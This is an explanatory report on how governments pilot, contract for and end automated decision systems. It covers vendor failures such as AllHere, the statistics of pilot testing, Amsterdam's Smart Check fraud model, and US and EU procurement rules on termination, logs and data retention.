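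Michigan had paid FAST more than US$51 million since 2011, according to Bridge Detroit's *He took down Michigan’s unemployment system. Now, he’s struggling to fix it*. Even if FAST had paid the whole US$180,000, that would be about 0.35 per cent of its income from the state. Other suppliers can learn little from so small an amount about whether coding an unlawful rule is expensive. The rulings on state action and causation are more useful to future claimants, though they come from one trial court and do not bind other courts.

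### A chatbot company that ran out of money

IBM could at least pay what it owed. In 2023, the Los Angeles school district hired a much smaller company, AllHere, under a five-year contract worth up to US$6 million. AllHere built Ed, a chatbot based on language models, to answer questions from pupils and parents about matters such as grades and attendance. Using Ed was optional, so this was not a mandatory deployment, but it shows how a supplier's failure affects a public customer.

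The district launched Ed, a chatbot built by AllHere, in March 2024. In June AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay, and the district switched the chatbot off. The district had paid AllHere about US$3 million. AllHere filed for liquidation in August.

In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with securities fraud, wire fraud and identity theft. They alleged that she told investors the company had earned about US$3.7 million in 2020, when it had earned about US$11,000, and that she obtained nearly US$10 million from them. The charges concerned investors' money, so the district could not use them directly to get a refund.

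In February 2026, FBI agents searched the district's headquarters and its superintendent's home. The court papers were sealed, but news organisations linked the searches to AllHere. The school board put the superintendent on paid leave, though a search warrant does not establish that anyone committed a crime.

### An indemnity from a bankrupt supplier

Public bodies often ask software suppliers for an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's losses if, for example, parents sue over a data breach. If the supplier goes into liquidation, lenders with security over its assets are paid first, and the customer normally has to share what is left with the other creditors.

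Suppose a failed company's assets sell for US$2.5 million. It owes US$2 million to a secured lender and US$10 million to other creditors, including US$3 million to a school district under an indemnity. Ignoring liquidation costs, the lender takes US$2 million and the others share US$500,000, or 5 cents on the dollar, so the district gets US$150,000. If parents sue only after the money is gone, the district may get nothing. Raising the indemnity from US$3 million to US$30 million would not increase the amount available to share.

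A liability cap and a supplier's insolvency both limit how much a customer can recover. The customer knows the cap when it signs the contract, but it may not discover how little the supplier can pay until the supplier has stopped responding.

### Pupils' data after the company has gone

Personal data can remain on a supplier's servers after its staff have left. A former AllHere engineer said that Ed's prompts included more pupil data than necessary, and that the company had shared data with outside firms and processed some of it abroad, contrary to the district's rules. If he was right, deleting AllHere's own database would not have removed every copy. A contract can require deletion, but a company in liquidation may no longer employ anyone who knows where the copies are.

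Customer records can also be one of a failed company's few valuable assets. In 2014 ConnectEDU, an American education company with data on millions of students, went bankrupt and planned to sell its assets. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, told the court that the company's privacy policy had promised users notice and a chance to delete their information before any sale. US bankruptcy law restricts sales that would break such a promise, but a court can approve them under certain conditions.

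### Recoveries after the claimants' own payments

The amounts leave out interest and each side's legal costs.

| Claim | Legal ground | Time taken | Gross amount | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana against IBM | Breach of contract | 9 years 5 months | US$127.7 million | State receives US$78.2 million |
| IBM against Indiana | Fees due under the contract | 9 years 5 months | US$49.5 million | IBM pays US$78.2 million |
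| Four Michigan claimants against FAST and CSG | Violation of due process | More than 6 years | US$180,000 | About US$45,000 each |
| Los Angeles schools and AllHere | Any claim would be against a bankrupt company | Liquidation began in August 2024 | Whatever the liquidation returns | About US$3 million spent, less any such return |

Indiana had a detailed contract and a solvent opponent and did best by far, but its net award was only about 18 per cent of the US$437 million it had paid IBM. Part of the unrecovered 82 per cent had paid for useful work, including technology that the state kept using in its Hybrid system.

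## Introducing a system in stages, and the results that should stop it

Governments recover so little from suppliers that they should look for faults before a system becomes compulsory. Indiana saw problems in its first 12 counties but still extended IBM's system to 47 more. A staged rollout makes it harder to expand a system despite known problems, because it puts a stage gate between steps, a point at which the rollout may continue only if conditions set in advance are met.

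### From shadow running to a mandate

In the first stage, shadow running, the software processes real cases while officials decide them as before, without seeing its output. Reviewers then examine the cases where officials and the software disagree, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software. They should also check some of the cases where the two agree, because both can make the same mistake, as they did in Michigan. The department behind Robodebt could have run such a test by applying income averaging to old cases for which it already had payslips, and comparing the results with the true debts before sending anyone a letter.

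Shadow running cannot show how people will respond to the system. No test on old files could have revealed that many Michigan claimants would never see MiDAS's questionnaire. The second stage is therefore a limited pilot, in which the software affects real decisions about a small number of people. A comparison group, preferably chosen at random, goes through the old process at the same time. Without this group, the agency cannot tell whether the software or something else, such as a rise in unemployment, changed the results.

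If the pilot goes well, the agency expands the system office by office in random order, using the offices still waiting as the comparison group. This need not delay the rollout, since few agencies can train all their staff at once. The authority makes the system mandatory only after publishing the results. South Korea's auditors gave similar advice when they told the education ministry to pilot new types of textbook, according to Asia Business Daily.

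### What 300 clean cases prove

Suppose an agency checks n independent cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a pilot finds no serious errors in 300 cases, the upper limit on the serious error rate is still about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A system that makes 500,000 decisions could therefore get as many as 5,000 of them seriously wrong. To lower that limit to 50, the agency would need 30,000 cases without a serious error. A small pilot can rule out a high rate of serious errors, but only appeals and continued checks will find the rarer ones.

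The formula also assumes that each case provides separate evidence. Pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable, and claims from one office share staff and local employers. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

D = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of people in each group and r measures how alike they are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 25 pupils in a class and r = 0.2, D is 5.8, so the class carries as much information as 25/5.8, or about four, independent pupils. Twelve such classes contain 300 pupils but count as only about 52, and the upper limit after a clean result is nearly 6 per cent instead of 1. It would take about 70 classes to get back to 1 per cent. Bigger classes would hardly help, since a class of 50 still counts as fewer than five pupils.

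Fixed rules are the extreme case. They give people in identical circumstances the same result, so r is 1 and testing any number of those people is equivalent to testing one. Three hundred error-free results for people with steady jobs would have revealed nothing about what Robodebt did to casual workers. Testers of a fixed rule should therefore test varied cases, such as a person whose job ended mid-year or a student who worked only in the holidays.

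### Stop conditions written before the results

Officials who have promised savings can usually find a reason to continue after a bad result. They should therefore write down the stop conditions before the pilot handles its first case, and name someone with the power to enforce them. The example conditions below, for a fraud-risk score, use invented thresholds.

| Result during the pilot | Consequence |
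|---|---|
| A payment stops without an official's decision | Pause the same day |
| More than 60 per cent of the first 500 flags prove wrong | End the pilot |
| Blameless people in one group are flagged over 1.25 times as often as those in another, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Correct the model and repeat the pilot |
| More than a tenth of objections wait longer than two weeks | Take no new cases until staff catch up |

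The choice of threshold matters as much as having one, as the Swedish insurance agency's lax fairness test showed.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If an agency tests each month's cases separately, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Staff who get used to false alarms may ignore a real one. The plan should fix the number of checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each than a single check would need.

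### Whether a year's delay is worth it

A pilot costs time, and whether that time is well spent depends on how likely the system is to fail and how expensive a failure would be. Take an invented system that would bring benefits of US$50 million a year for five years if it works, and cost US$300 million in refunds, compensation and wasted spending if it fails after a national launch. Officials think it has a 70 per cent chance of working. The expected value of launching nationally at once is

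0.7 × 250 − 0.3 × 300 = US$85 million.

The alternative is a one-year pilot that costs US$5 million. The delay reduces the benefits of a good system from US$250 million to US$200 million, because the system will still be out of date at the end of the same five years and so will be in full use for only four. The pilot wrongly stops a good system 10 per cent of the time and fails to stop a bad one 20 per cent of the time.

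| Branch of the decision tree | Probability | Result (US$ million) | Contribution (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good system passes the pilot | 63% | 195 | 122.9 |
| Good system wrongly stopped | 7% | −5 | −0.4 |
| Bad system stopped | 24% | −5 | −1.2 |
| Bad system missed and launched | 6% | −305 | −18.3 |
| Expected value of piloting first | | | 103.0 |

Here the pilot is worth US$18 million more than an immediate launch, even after subtracting a year's lost benefits. But launching at once would be better if officials were more than about 76 per cent sure that the system worked, or if a failure would cost less than US$225 million. Officials who favour a project tend to overestimate its chances, so someone outside the project should estimate the chance of success, which is 70 per cent here. The cost of failure is also easy to underestimate, because it grows with every month that a faulty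 system stays in use.

### The case for moving faster

People who would benefit from a good system go without it while the authority tests it. If adaptive exercises help a child who is stuck on subtraction, and the school waits a year to introduce them, the child misses a year of help. The decision tree includes this loss only if somebody has put a fair value on it. The argument against waiting is strongest when the existing process is bad, for example when claimants wait months for a decision that software could help staff make in a week.

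Pilots can also mislead when they attract enthusiasts. Suppose 30 per cent of teachers are keen on a product and their pupils gain six points in a test, while the other teachers' pupils lose one point because the software takes time away from lessons. A pilot with volunteers would show a gain of six points, but a national mandate would produce an average gain of 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1 points. The remedy is to choose pilot schools at random from all schools, including reluctant ones, and to count the pupils of teachers who stop using the product. Korean publishers instead surveyed active users.

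The hardest objection to answer is that companies may not invest in a pilot. A publisher that expects to spread its costs over a whole year group cannot recover them from forty schools, so it may refuse to build anything without a promised market. The government may then have to pay for the pilot version itself, as South Korea did when it reimbursed the development of its older digital textbooks. That is expensive and may attract fewer companies. But even with a promised market, the product could still fail or the policy could change, and companies would find this out after they had hired their staff.

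### How Amsterdam designed Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a welfare-fraud model shows what a careful pilot can and cannot establish. Caseworkers in the city review each welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit people at home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to conduct fewer investigations, have a larger share of them be justified, and reduce bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

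Smart Check was a machine-learning model trained on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score for each application from 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The developers chose a type of model that let staff see how each characteristic affected a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

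More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The labels also depended partly on caseworkers' own judgement.

### A test without consequences, and a correction

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. This was a form of shadow running, because staff reinvestigated the flagged applications with no consequences for the applicants. The first version produced these results.

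| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30 per cent worse on that measure and 70 per cent worse on the third, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last. If one group's applications need investigating more often than another's, a correction that narrows the gap on one measure will widen it on another. A stop condition that only requires a model to be "fair" therefore cannot be applied until someone chooses the measure.

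The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and foreigners, the opposite of the model's bias.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 50 of 100 Western applicants are worth investigating. To make both rates 55 per cent, the developers count each of the 60 as 0.92 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.13. For Western applicants, the weights are 1.10 and 0.90. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an application is worth investigating.

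The correction almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not checked for bias.

The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, called for an end to it in March 2022. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify profiling everyone who applied. The city dropped some variables in response, including age, but went ahead.

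### What the live pilot found

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 new applications over several months. The model flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were correct about as often as caseworkers'. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged.

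The model probably flagged too many applications because it had learned from data in which bad applications were far more common than in real life. That made the cut-off of 0.56 too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but chance may have played a part. Suppose the model flagged a fifth of the 1,600 applications and half of those flags were wrong, which makes 160 wrong flags. If equal numbers of men and women applied, a 22 per cent difference means that 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even with an unbiased model, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in five. On these assumptions, there were enough applications to reveal over-flagging but too few to settle whether the model discriminated.

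Accounts of the pilot disagree. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. One reason may be the lack of a comparison group. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications as the model.

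The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, may explain how both accounts arose. It describes an employee checking whether each application that Smart Check flagged needed investigation. Such checks show how many flags were wrong, but not which applications a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

### Amsterdam's decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. The city council later agreed with his decision. No pilot could have met that condition, because even if a pilot finds no difference between groups, a small one could still exist. The city could have set a testable condition by stating the largest difference between groups it would accept and the number of cases needed to measure it.

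Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing to produce a larger sample. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, thought a larger sample would not fully solve the problem. A model might treat migrants fairly on average but still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Each subdivision leaves fewer cases to test, so some biases will always be too hard to detect.

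The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project and another €35,000 on Deloitte, together less than a quarter of one year's projected savings. Any later review of the model's live flags would cover fewer than 1,600 applications.

The decision also had a downside for applicants, who went back to a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. By mid-2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". His criticism is fair, because the old process never had to pass the test that the model failed.

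### Prototypes that the British welfare department dropped

*AI use for welfare system in doubt* (Toth, 2025) reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had shelved at least six AI projects at the prototype stage. They included Aigent, which summarised evidence for decision letters about disability payments, and A-cubed, which searched official guidance for advice that jobcentre staff could use to help people towards work. Two months earlier, the department had presented both as examples of AI's potential.

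The government replied that such projects are deliberately short and that it does not expect all of them to last under its policy of "scan, pilot, scale". This is a good defence, since a pilot stage that every project passes serves no purpose. But the government gave no test results in its reply, so other agencies cannot tell whether the tools were inaccurate, too expensive or unpopular with staff. Agencies can learn more from Amsterdam's failure, because the city let journalists examine several versions of its model and data from the pilot.

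The same department has been much slower to give up a system already in use. Since 2021 it has used an algorithm to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. After nearly five years it had brought only a minimal financial return, and the department admitted that the algorithm needed retraining, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

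### What US agencies must do before high-impact use

In April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office, set minimum practices for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public services. Before using it, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and write an impact assessment. The assessment compares the expected benefit with the existing process and covers the data, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer from the agency who did not work on the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal.

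The memorandum exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and approved by the agency's chief AI officer. Where possible, the agency must let people opt out. Some exemption makes sense, because an agency needs a pilot to learn how a system performs. But the memorandum sets no maximum size or length, so an agency could keep calling a system a pilot for years. The chief AI officer can also waive individual requirements.

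The rules exclude software that follows only human-written rules, so they would not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS, which were among the most expensive failures, even if a federal agency had been responsible for them. They also don't require a comparison group or specify a test result that must stop a launch, so an agency could record a poor result, have an official accept the risk, and still launch.

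Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop using the systems, and compliance was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies and published inventories of the 28 agencies it contacted. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems and stopped using four others. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from some systems, so the requirement no longer applied to them. Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments had not published updates.

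### Europe's postponed assessments

The EU's AI Act will require public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy most high-risk systems (European Commission, *Article 27*). They must describe who will be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do if it does. They must also update the assessment when circumstances change, according to the law firm Freshfields. An authority can do all of this on paper, without running a pilot. Like the American rules, the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

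The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. In a text published by the Council of the EU, lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Late standards are a reasonable excuse for a company that has to prove its product meets them, but a weaker one for a welfare office, which needs no European standard to compare software with its own caseworkers.

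Other parts of the amendment make testing easier. Authorities can reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessments, and developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless they significantly change the design sooner. A ministry that launches a high-risk system in November 2027 therefore has nearly three years to comply, while one that launches the same system a month later must comply from the start.

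## Contract and legal terms for ending a deployment

Public bodies can protect themselves now by writing an exit plan into their contracts, without waiting for the postponed European rules. An exit plan is an agreed procedure for ending the use of a system, covering data, records, service continuity and cost. An authority should negotiate it before signing, while it can still choose another vendor. Chicago announced the end of its ShotSpotter deployment three days before the contract expired, which was too late to get good terms.

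### The price of cancelling after one year

If a contract lets the government terminate for convenience, without a breach, but sets no price for doing so, the two sides will argue about the price afterwards. One solution is a payment that declines as the vendor recovers its setup costs through fees. If K is the setup cost, n the length of the contract in years and t the number of years completed, then

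payment = K × (n − t)/n.

Suppose a vendor spends US$12 million setting up a system and US$6 million a year running it, and charges US$10 million a year over a four-year contract. Spread over the contract, setup costs US$3 million a year, leaving a profit of US$1 million a year. The table shows the vendor's position in US$ million.

| Contract ends after | Fees received | Costs incurred | Result with no payment | Declining payment | Result with the payment |
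|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 18 | −8 | 9 | +1 |
| 2 years | 20 | 24 | −4 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 years | 30 | 30 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| 4 years (full term) | 40 | 36 | +4 | 0 | +4 |

If the government cancels after one year, it pays US$19 million in total with the declining payment and US$10 million without it. With no right to cancel, it would probably owe the remaining US$30 million in fees, less the US$18 million in running costs that the vendor avoids, for a total of US$22 million including the US$10 million for the first year.

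A government that pays nothing on cancellation saves less than it appears to, because vendors raise their prices to cover the risk. A vendor that sees a 20 per cent chance of cancellation after one year, and otherwise expects to complete the contract, would have to charge about US$10.53 million a year to expect the same profit as with the declining payment. The government would then expect to spend US$35.8 million with or without the payment. But without it, a cancellation would cost the vendor about US$7.5 million, which a large company could absorb but a small one might not survive.

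A termination payment can also discourage officials from stopping a harmful system. In the earlier example of an agency sending wrong debt notices, the liability grew by US$3 million a month, so a US$9 million payment would be worthwhile if it ended the system more than three months sooner. But the official who has to find the US$9 million may not be responsible for the budget that pays the refunds.

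Vendors may also exaggerate their setup costs, so the contract should limit reimbursement to proven costs, with the declining amount as a ceiling. It should also rule out payment if the vendor's breach caused the termination. Britain's Model Services Contract, a government template for large and complex services, includes a schedule of maximum termination payments for each contract year.

### Stage payments, expiry dates and changes of policy

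Paying in stages limits how much a vendor has spent when a rollout stops. In the example above, the government could order US$2 million of setup work for a pilot, US$4 million for the first group of offices and the last US$6 million only after those offices had met the conditions for a national launch. If the government cancelled after the pilot, US$2 million of setup costs would be at stake instead of US$12 million. Small orders may cost more per office, and vendors will try to put as much of the price as possible into the first stage. Staged payment fails if it depends only on delivery, because a vendor can deliver software on time that miscalculates benefits.

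An expiry date ends the contract, or the legal authority to use the system, unless someone decides to renew it. OMB's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) advises agencies to set "criteria for sunsetting the use of an AI system" where practicable, and suggests reconsidering a system if its costs rise, the agency's needs change or it performs poorly. A review takes staff time and achieves little if the agency has no alternative ready and has to renew. For a service that takes nine months to replace, the review should come about a year before the contract expires.

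The contract should also state who pays if a later law or policy removes the vendor's market. The Korean publishers had no such term, and one limited to new legislation would not have covered the ministry's earlier decision to let schools choose. A broader clause could cover any official act that removes the mandate and reimburse proven costs up to a cap. This would create a contingent liability for the government, so the finance ministry should approve the clause before anyone announces the mandate. Without that approval, the promise may be worthless, especially if the money has to come from local offices that never agreed to pay.

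### Logs that can explain an old decision

An audit right lets an agency inspect a system, but to correct a past decision, the agency also has to know what the system did at the time. For each decision, a log should record the data used, the version of the rule or model, the output, and what the official did with that output. Keeping these logs takes storage and some staff time. If the log leaves out the version, a vendor's routine update can make older decisions impossible to reproduce.

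OMB's April 2025 memorandum requires AI contracts to let agencies evaluate the system regularly, and vendors must give them "the access and time necessary" to do so independently. Agencies must use test data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not be able to see. The memorandum also directs agencies to plan for keeping the components needed to run and monitor a system available for as long as necessary. An agency will need those components if it later has to rerun old cases.

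Access is harder to secure when the vendor resells or adapts another company's model. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US federal agencies, drafted a contract clause for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal suppliers, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that many contractors could not hand over details of how a model works internally, because the developer keeps them secret.

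GSA's June draft had already exempted source code, model weights and trade secrets, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency can still test a product with these exemptions by running its own cases through it, but it may be unable to explain one person's result. That is tolerable for a tool that drafts emails, but for decisions about benefits, the agency should buy only from a vendor that can keep each version available and help explain what that version did.

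### Keeping the service running

A manual fallback lets staff take over when the software stops. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month and an official can decide 100 by hand. The agency needs 100 officials, and if only 40 remain, the backlog grows by 6,000 claims a month. Keeping the other 60 idle would use up much of the saving from automation. A cheaper plan is to keep written procedures, a list of trained staff in other jobs who can return, and an order of priority that puts people without income first.

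Fallbacks tend to decay unnoticed, as experienced staff leave and forms go out of date. An agency can test its fallback by having one office work by hand for a few days each year. England's exam boards had a better fallback than most, since they already held the teachers' grades.

Vendor help during the transition covers moving the data, explaining how the vendor configured the system and training whoever takes over. The parties should agree on daily rates for this work at the start, because after a cancellation only the old vendor can do it. They should also agree on prices for anything the agency may want to keep, as Indiana had to pay IBM for its subcontracts. Even with agreed prices, the vendor has little reason to assign good engineers to a departing customer unless the agency holds back part of the final fee until the replacement works.

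If an agency's data is in a proprietary format, leaving the vendor can be too expensive. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the clause's first draft, required export tools that preserve the links between records, so that another system could rebuild them. The June draft barred vendors from imposing extra costs that materially hinder a move. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement called this ban unreasonable because some exports require work beyond the standard product. One compromise is to include a standard export in the price and agree a rate for anything more. The agency should test the export every year, or it may not discover that the files are unusable until it tries to leave.

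### Bankrupt suppliers and equipment left in the street

AllHere's collapse left Los Angeles schools with few assets to claim against. Under a performance bond, a bank or insurer pays the customer an agreed sum if the vendor fails. At an assumed annual premium of 2 per cent, a US$3 million bond costs US$60,000 a year, which the vendor will add to its price. Many young companies cannot get a bond.

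Under an escrow agreement, a third party holds a copy of the software and releases it if the vendor collapses. This is cheaper, but the copy is useless if nobody can run it or if it depends on another company's model. American bankruptcy law generally overrides a clause that ends a contract merely because the other party has gone bankrupt. The agency should therefore have the right to leave at earlier warning signs, such as the vendor missing service targets or failing to pay its staff. For a small contract, paying monthly for work already done and keeping a recent copy of the data may be enough protection.

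Cameras and sensors need their own contract term because the vendor often owns them. Evanston had to cover up Flock's cameras while it waited for the company to remove them. A contract can set a date for switching off and removing equipment, forbid reinstallation without written permission, and let the city remove and store the devices at the vendor's expense after the deadline. The vendor will include the removal cost in its price. The contract should also restrict data sharing from the start, because removing a camera does not retrieve data that has already been shared.

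### What the agency owes the people affected

A contract mainly protects the parties who sign it, so claimants need legislation or published rules that set out the duties owed to them. These should also cover software that an agency builds itself, as Australia's government did with Robodebt. The duties should take effect on the day the system stops.

The agency should hold every unfavourable decision that the system has influenced but staff have not yet issued. It should continue existing payments and handle urgent applications by hand, because freezing all decisions would leave new applicants without money. Some of the people the agency pays in the meantime will turn out not to qualify.

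The pause on debt collection has to cover deductions from benefits, seizures of tax refunds and wages, and collection by private debt collectors. If an agency collects US$100 a month on each of 20,000 debts, a six-month pause delays US$12 million. If a fifth of the debts are wrong, the pause also avoids taking US$2.4 million from people who do not owe it. Pauses often fail because one collection channel runs automatically and nobody switches it off. The pause should also stop interest and appeal deadlines from running, or people will be worse off for having waited.

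The agency should write to everyone affected, including people who paid without complaint. The letter should explain what was decided, what part the software played, why the result may be wrong and what the person has to do, if anything. At an assumed A$3 a letter, writing to all 433,000 people with invalid Robodebts would cost about A$1.3 million, far less than the refunds. Michigan's experience shows that a message in an abandoned online account is not enough, so the agency should look for current addresses in other official records and use more than one channel. The time limit for a claim should run from this notice, not the original decision, which the person may never have seen.

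If an agency's records show that a decision was wrong, the agency should correct it without waiting for an application, as Australia did with the Robodebt refunds.

### Deleting data without destroying the evidence

Privacy law and good security practice favour deleting people's data as soon as a system ends, but someone who wants a decision corrected needs that data to prove it was wrong.

A sensible privacy term can destroy evidence. Under draft terms GSA proposed in June, a vendor must "securely and permanently delete" government data and custom developments, including models adapted for an agency and every backup, when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If the officer forgets to do so for a system that learned from data, the agency could lose both the old records and the model needed to work out who was wrongly flagged.

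The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that vendors may have a legal duty to keep data, for example during a lawsuit or audit. It also noted that backups expire on fixed cycles and that a vendor often cannot purge them from another company's servers. It asked that vendors be allowed to keep data the law requires them to keep, provided they tell the agency why and keep protecting it.

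A safer default is for the vendor to return a complete copy of the data, including logs and the model version. The agency checks that it can open the files and rerun a sample of old decisions, and only then orders the vendor to delete its copies. The agency moves the data from everyday use to a sealed archive that only staff handling reviews, appeals or claims can open. This would also solve the problem with Chicago's risk scores, which the inspector general wanted removed from police databases even though a person harmed by a score would need it as evidence.

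Under European data protection law, the right to erasure does not apply to data needed for legal claims. If an authority no longer needs a person's data but the person needs it for a claim, they can ask the authority to restrict its use instead of deleting it.

Short retention periods are a problem because people discover errors late. GSA's first draft required vendors to keep logs for at least 90 days after a security incident, which would not cover a wrongly refused benefit. The EU's AI Act will require public bodies using high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Six months would have been too short for Kristen Mendyk in Michigan, and Robodebt claims will still depend on old records in 2028.

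An archive holds sensitive information about people who may no longer want to deal with the agency, and hackers could steal it. The agency should set a deletion date when it creates the archive, based on the longest period allowed for bringing a claim, and extend the date only if cases are still open.

### Charging the vendor for the shutdown

A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal contracts for LLMs to state that "decommissioning costs shall be charged to the vendor" if an agency terminates the contract because the vendor broke it and did not fix the breach within a reasonable time (Federal Register, 2025). The order's main aim is political neutrality, and it requires models to follow "unbiased AI principles", which call for truthful answers and ideological neutrality.

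OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to carry out the order. It advises them to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment under the contract", which makes it easier to terminate for default if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It does not mention decommissioning costs, which GSA addressed in its clause on terms that changed with each version.

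| Version | When the vendor pays for decommissioning | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 draft | The agency terminates for violating the unbiased AI principles | None |
| June 2026 draft | The vendor also fails to fix the violation after written notice | A percentage that the contracting officer fills in |
| Final clause | The agency terminates for cause | 25 per cent of the affected order |

The limit in the final clause comes from Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If an order is worth US$8 million and closing the system costs US$3 million, the vendor pays at most US$2 million. The limit depends on the software's price, not on how deeply an agency has built it into its work. A US$100,000 subscription that hundreds of offices rely on could cost US$1 million to unwind, and the vendor would pay at most US$25,000.

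The final clause also allows the government to suspend use of an LLM "at any time", whereas the drafts allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. This right is valuable when a system is harming people, but fees may continue during a suspension, so each order should also state what the agency pays then.

Such a clause would have recovered little in the main cases so far, because it covers LLMs, which none of the benefit systems used. It also depends on the vendor being at fault, but in Australia the government wrote the unlawful rule, and in South Korea the government changed the policy. Listing decommissioning costs in the contract would also help, because the parties may otherwise disagree about whether they include temporary staff, letters to claimants or the price of a replacement.

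### Which texts are binding

The OMB memoranda bind federal agencies, but they bind vendors only once an agency puts the terms into a contract. The April 2025 memorandum covers AI contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, as well as later renewals, but not national security systems. It requires terms on testing and on avoiding dependence on one vendor. It mostly just recommends steps for ending a contract, such as agreeing how to transfer data.

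The December 2025 memorandum applies to new LLM purchases. Under it, agencies should also change existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before they extend them. Hickok (2026) criticised this as weak scrutiny of existing contracts and objected that vendors can evaluate themselves. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Individual departments can turn it into binding procurement policy, as the US Department of Energy did in its guidance (DOE, 2026).

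GSA's AI contract clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, though it departs from the normal regulations and formal rulemaking is still to come. Where it applies, the clause overrides the vendor's terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply to an LLM that a contractor uses only in its internal systems.

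The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties beyond those in a contract. If a public body has reason to think that a high-risk system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the supplier and the regulator and "shall suspend the use of that system". For stand-alone systems, this duty has been postponed to December 2027. The EU's voluntary model clauses for buying AI cover matters such as data sets, audits and explaining decisions, but leave payment and liability to the rest of the contract. A buyer that uses them therefore still has to negotiate what it would owe for ending the contract.

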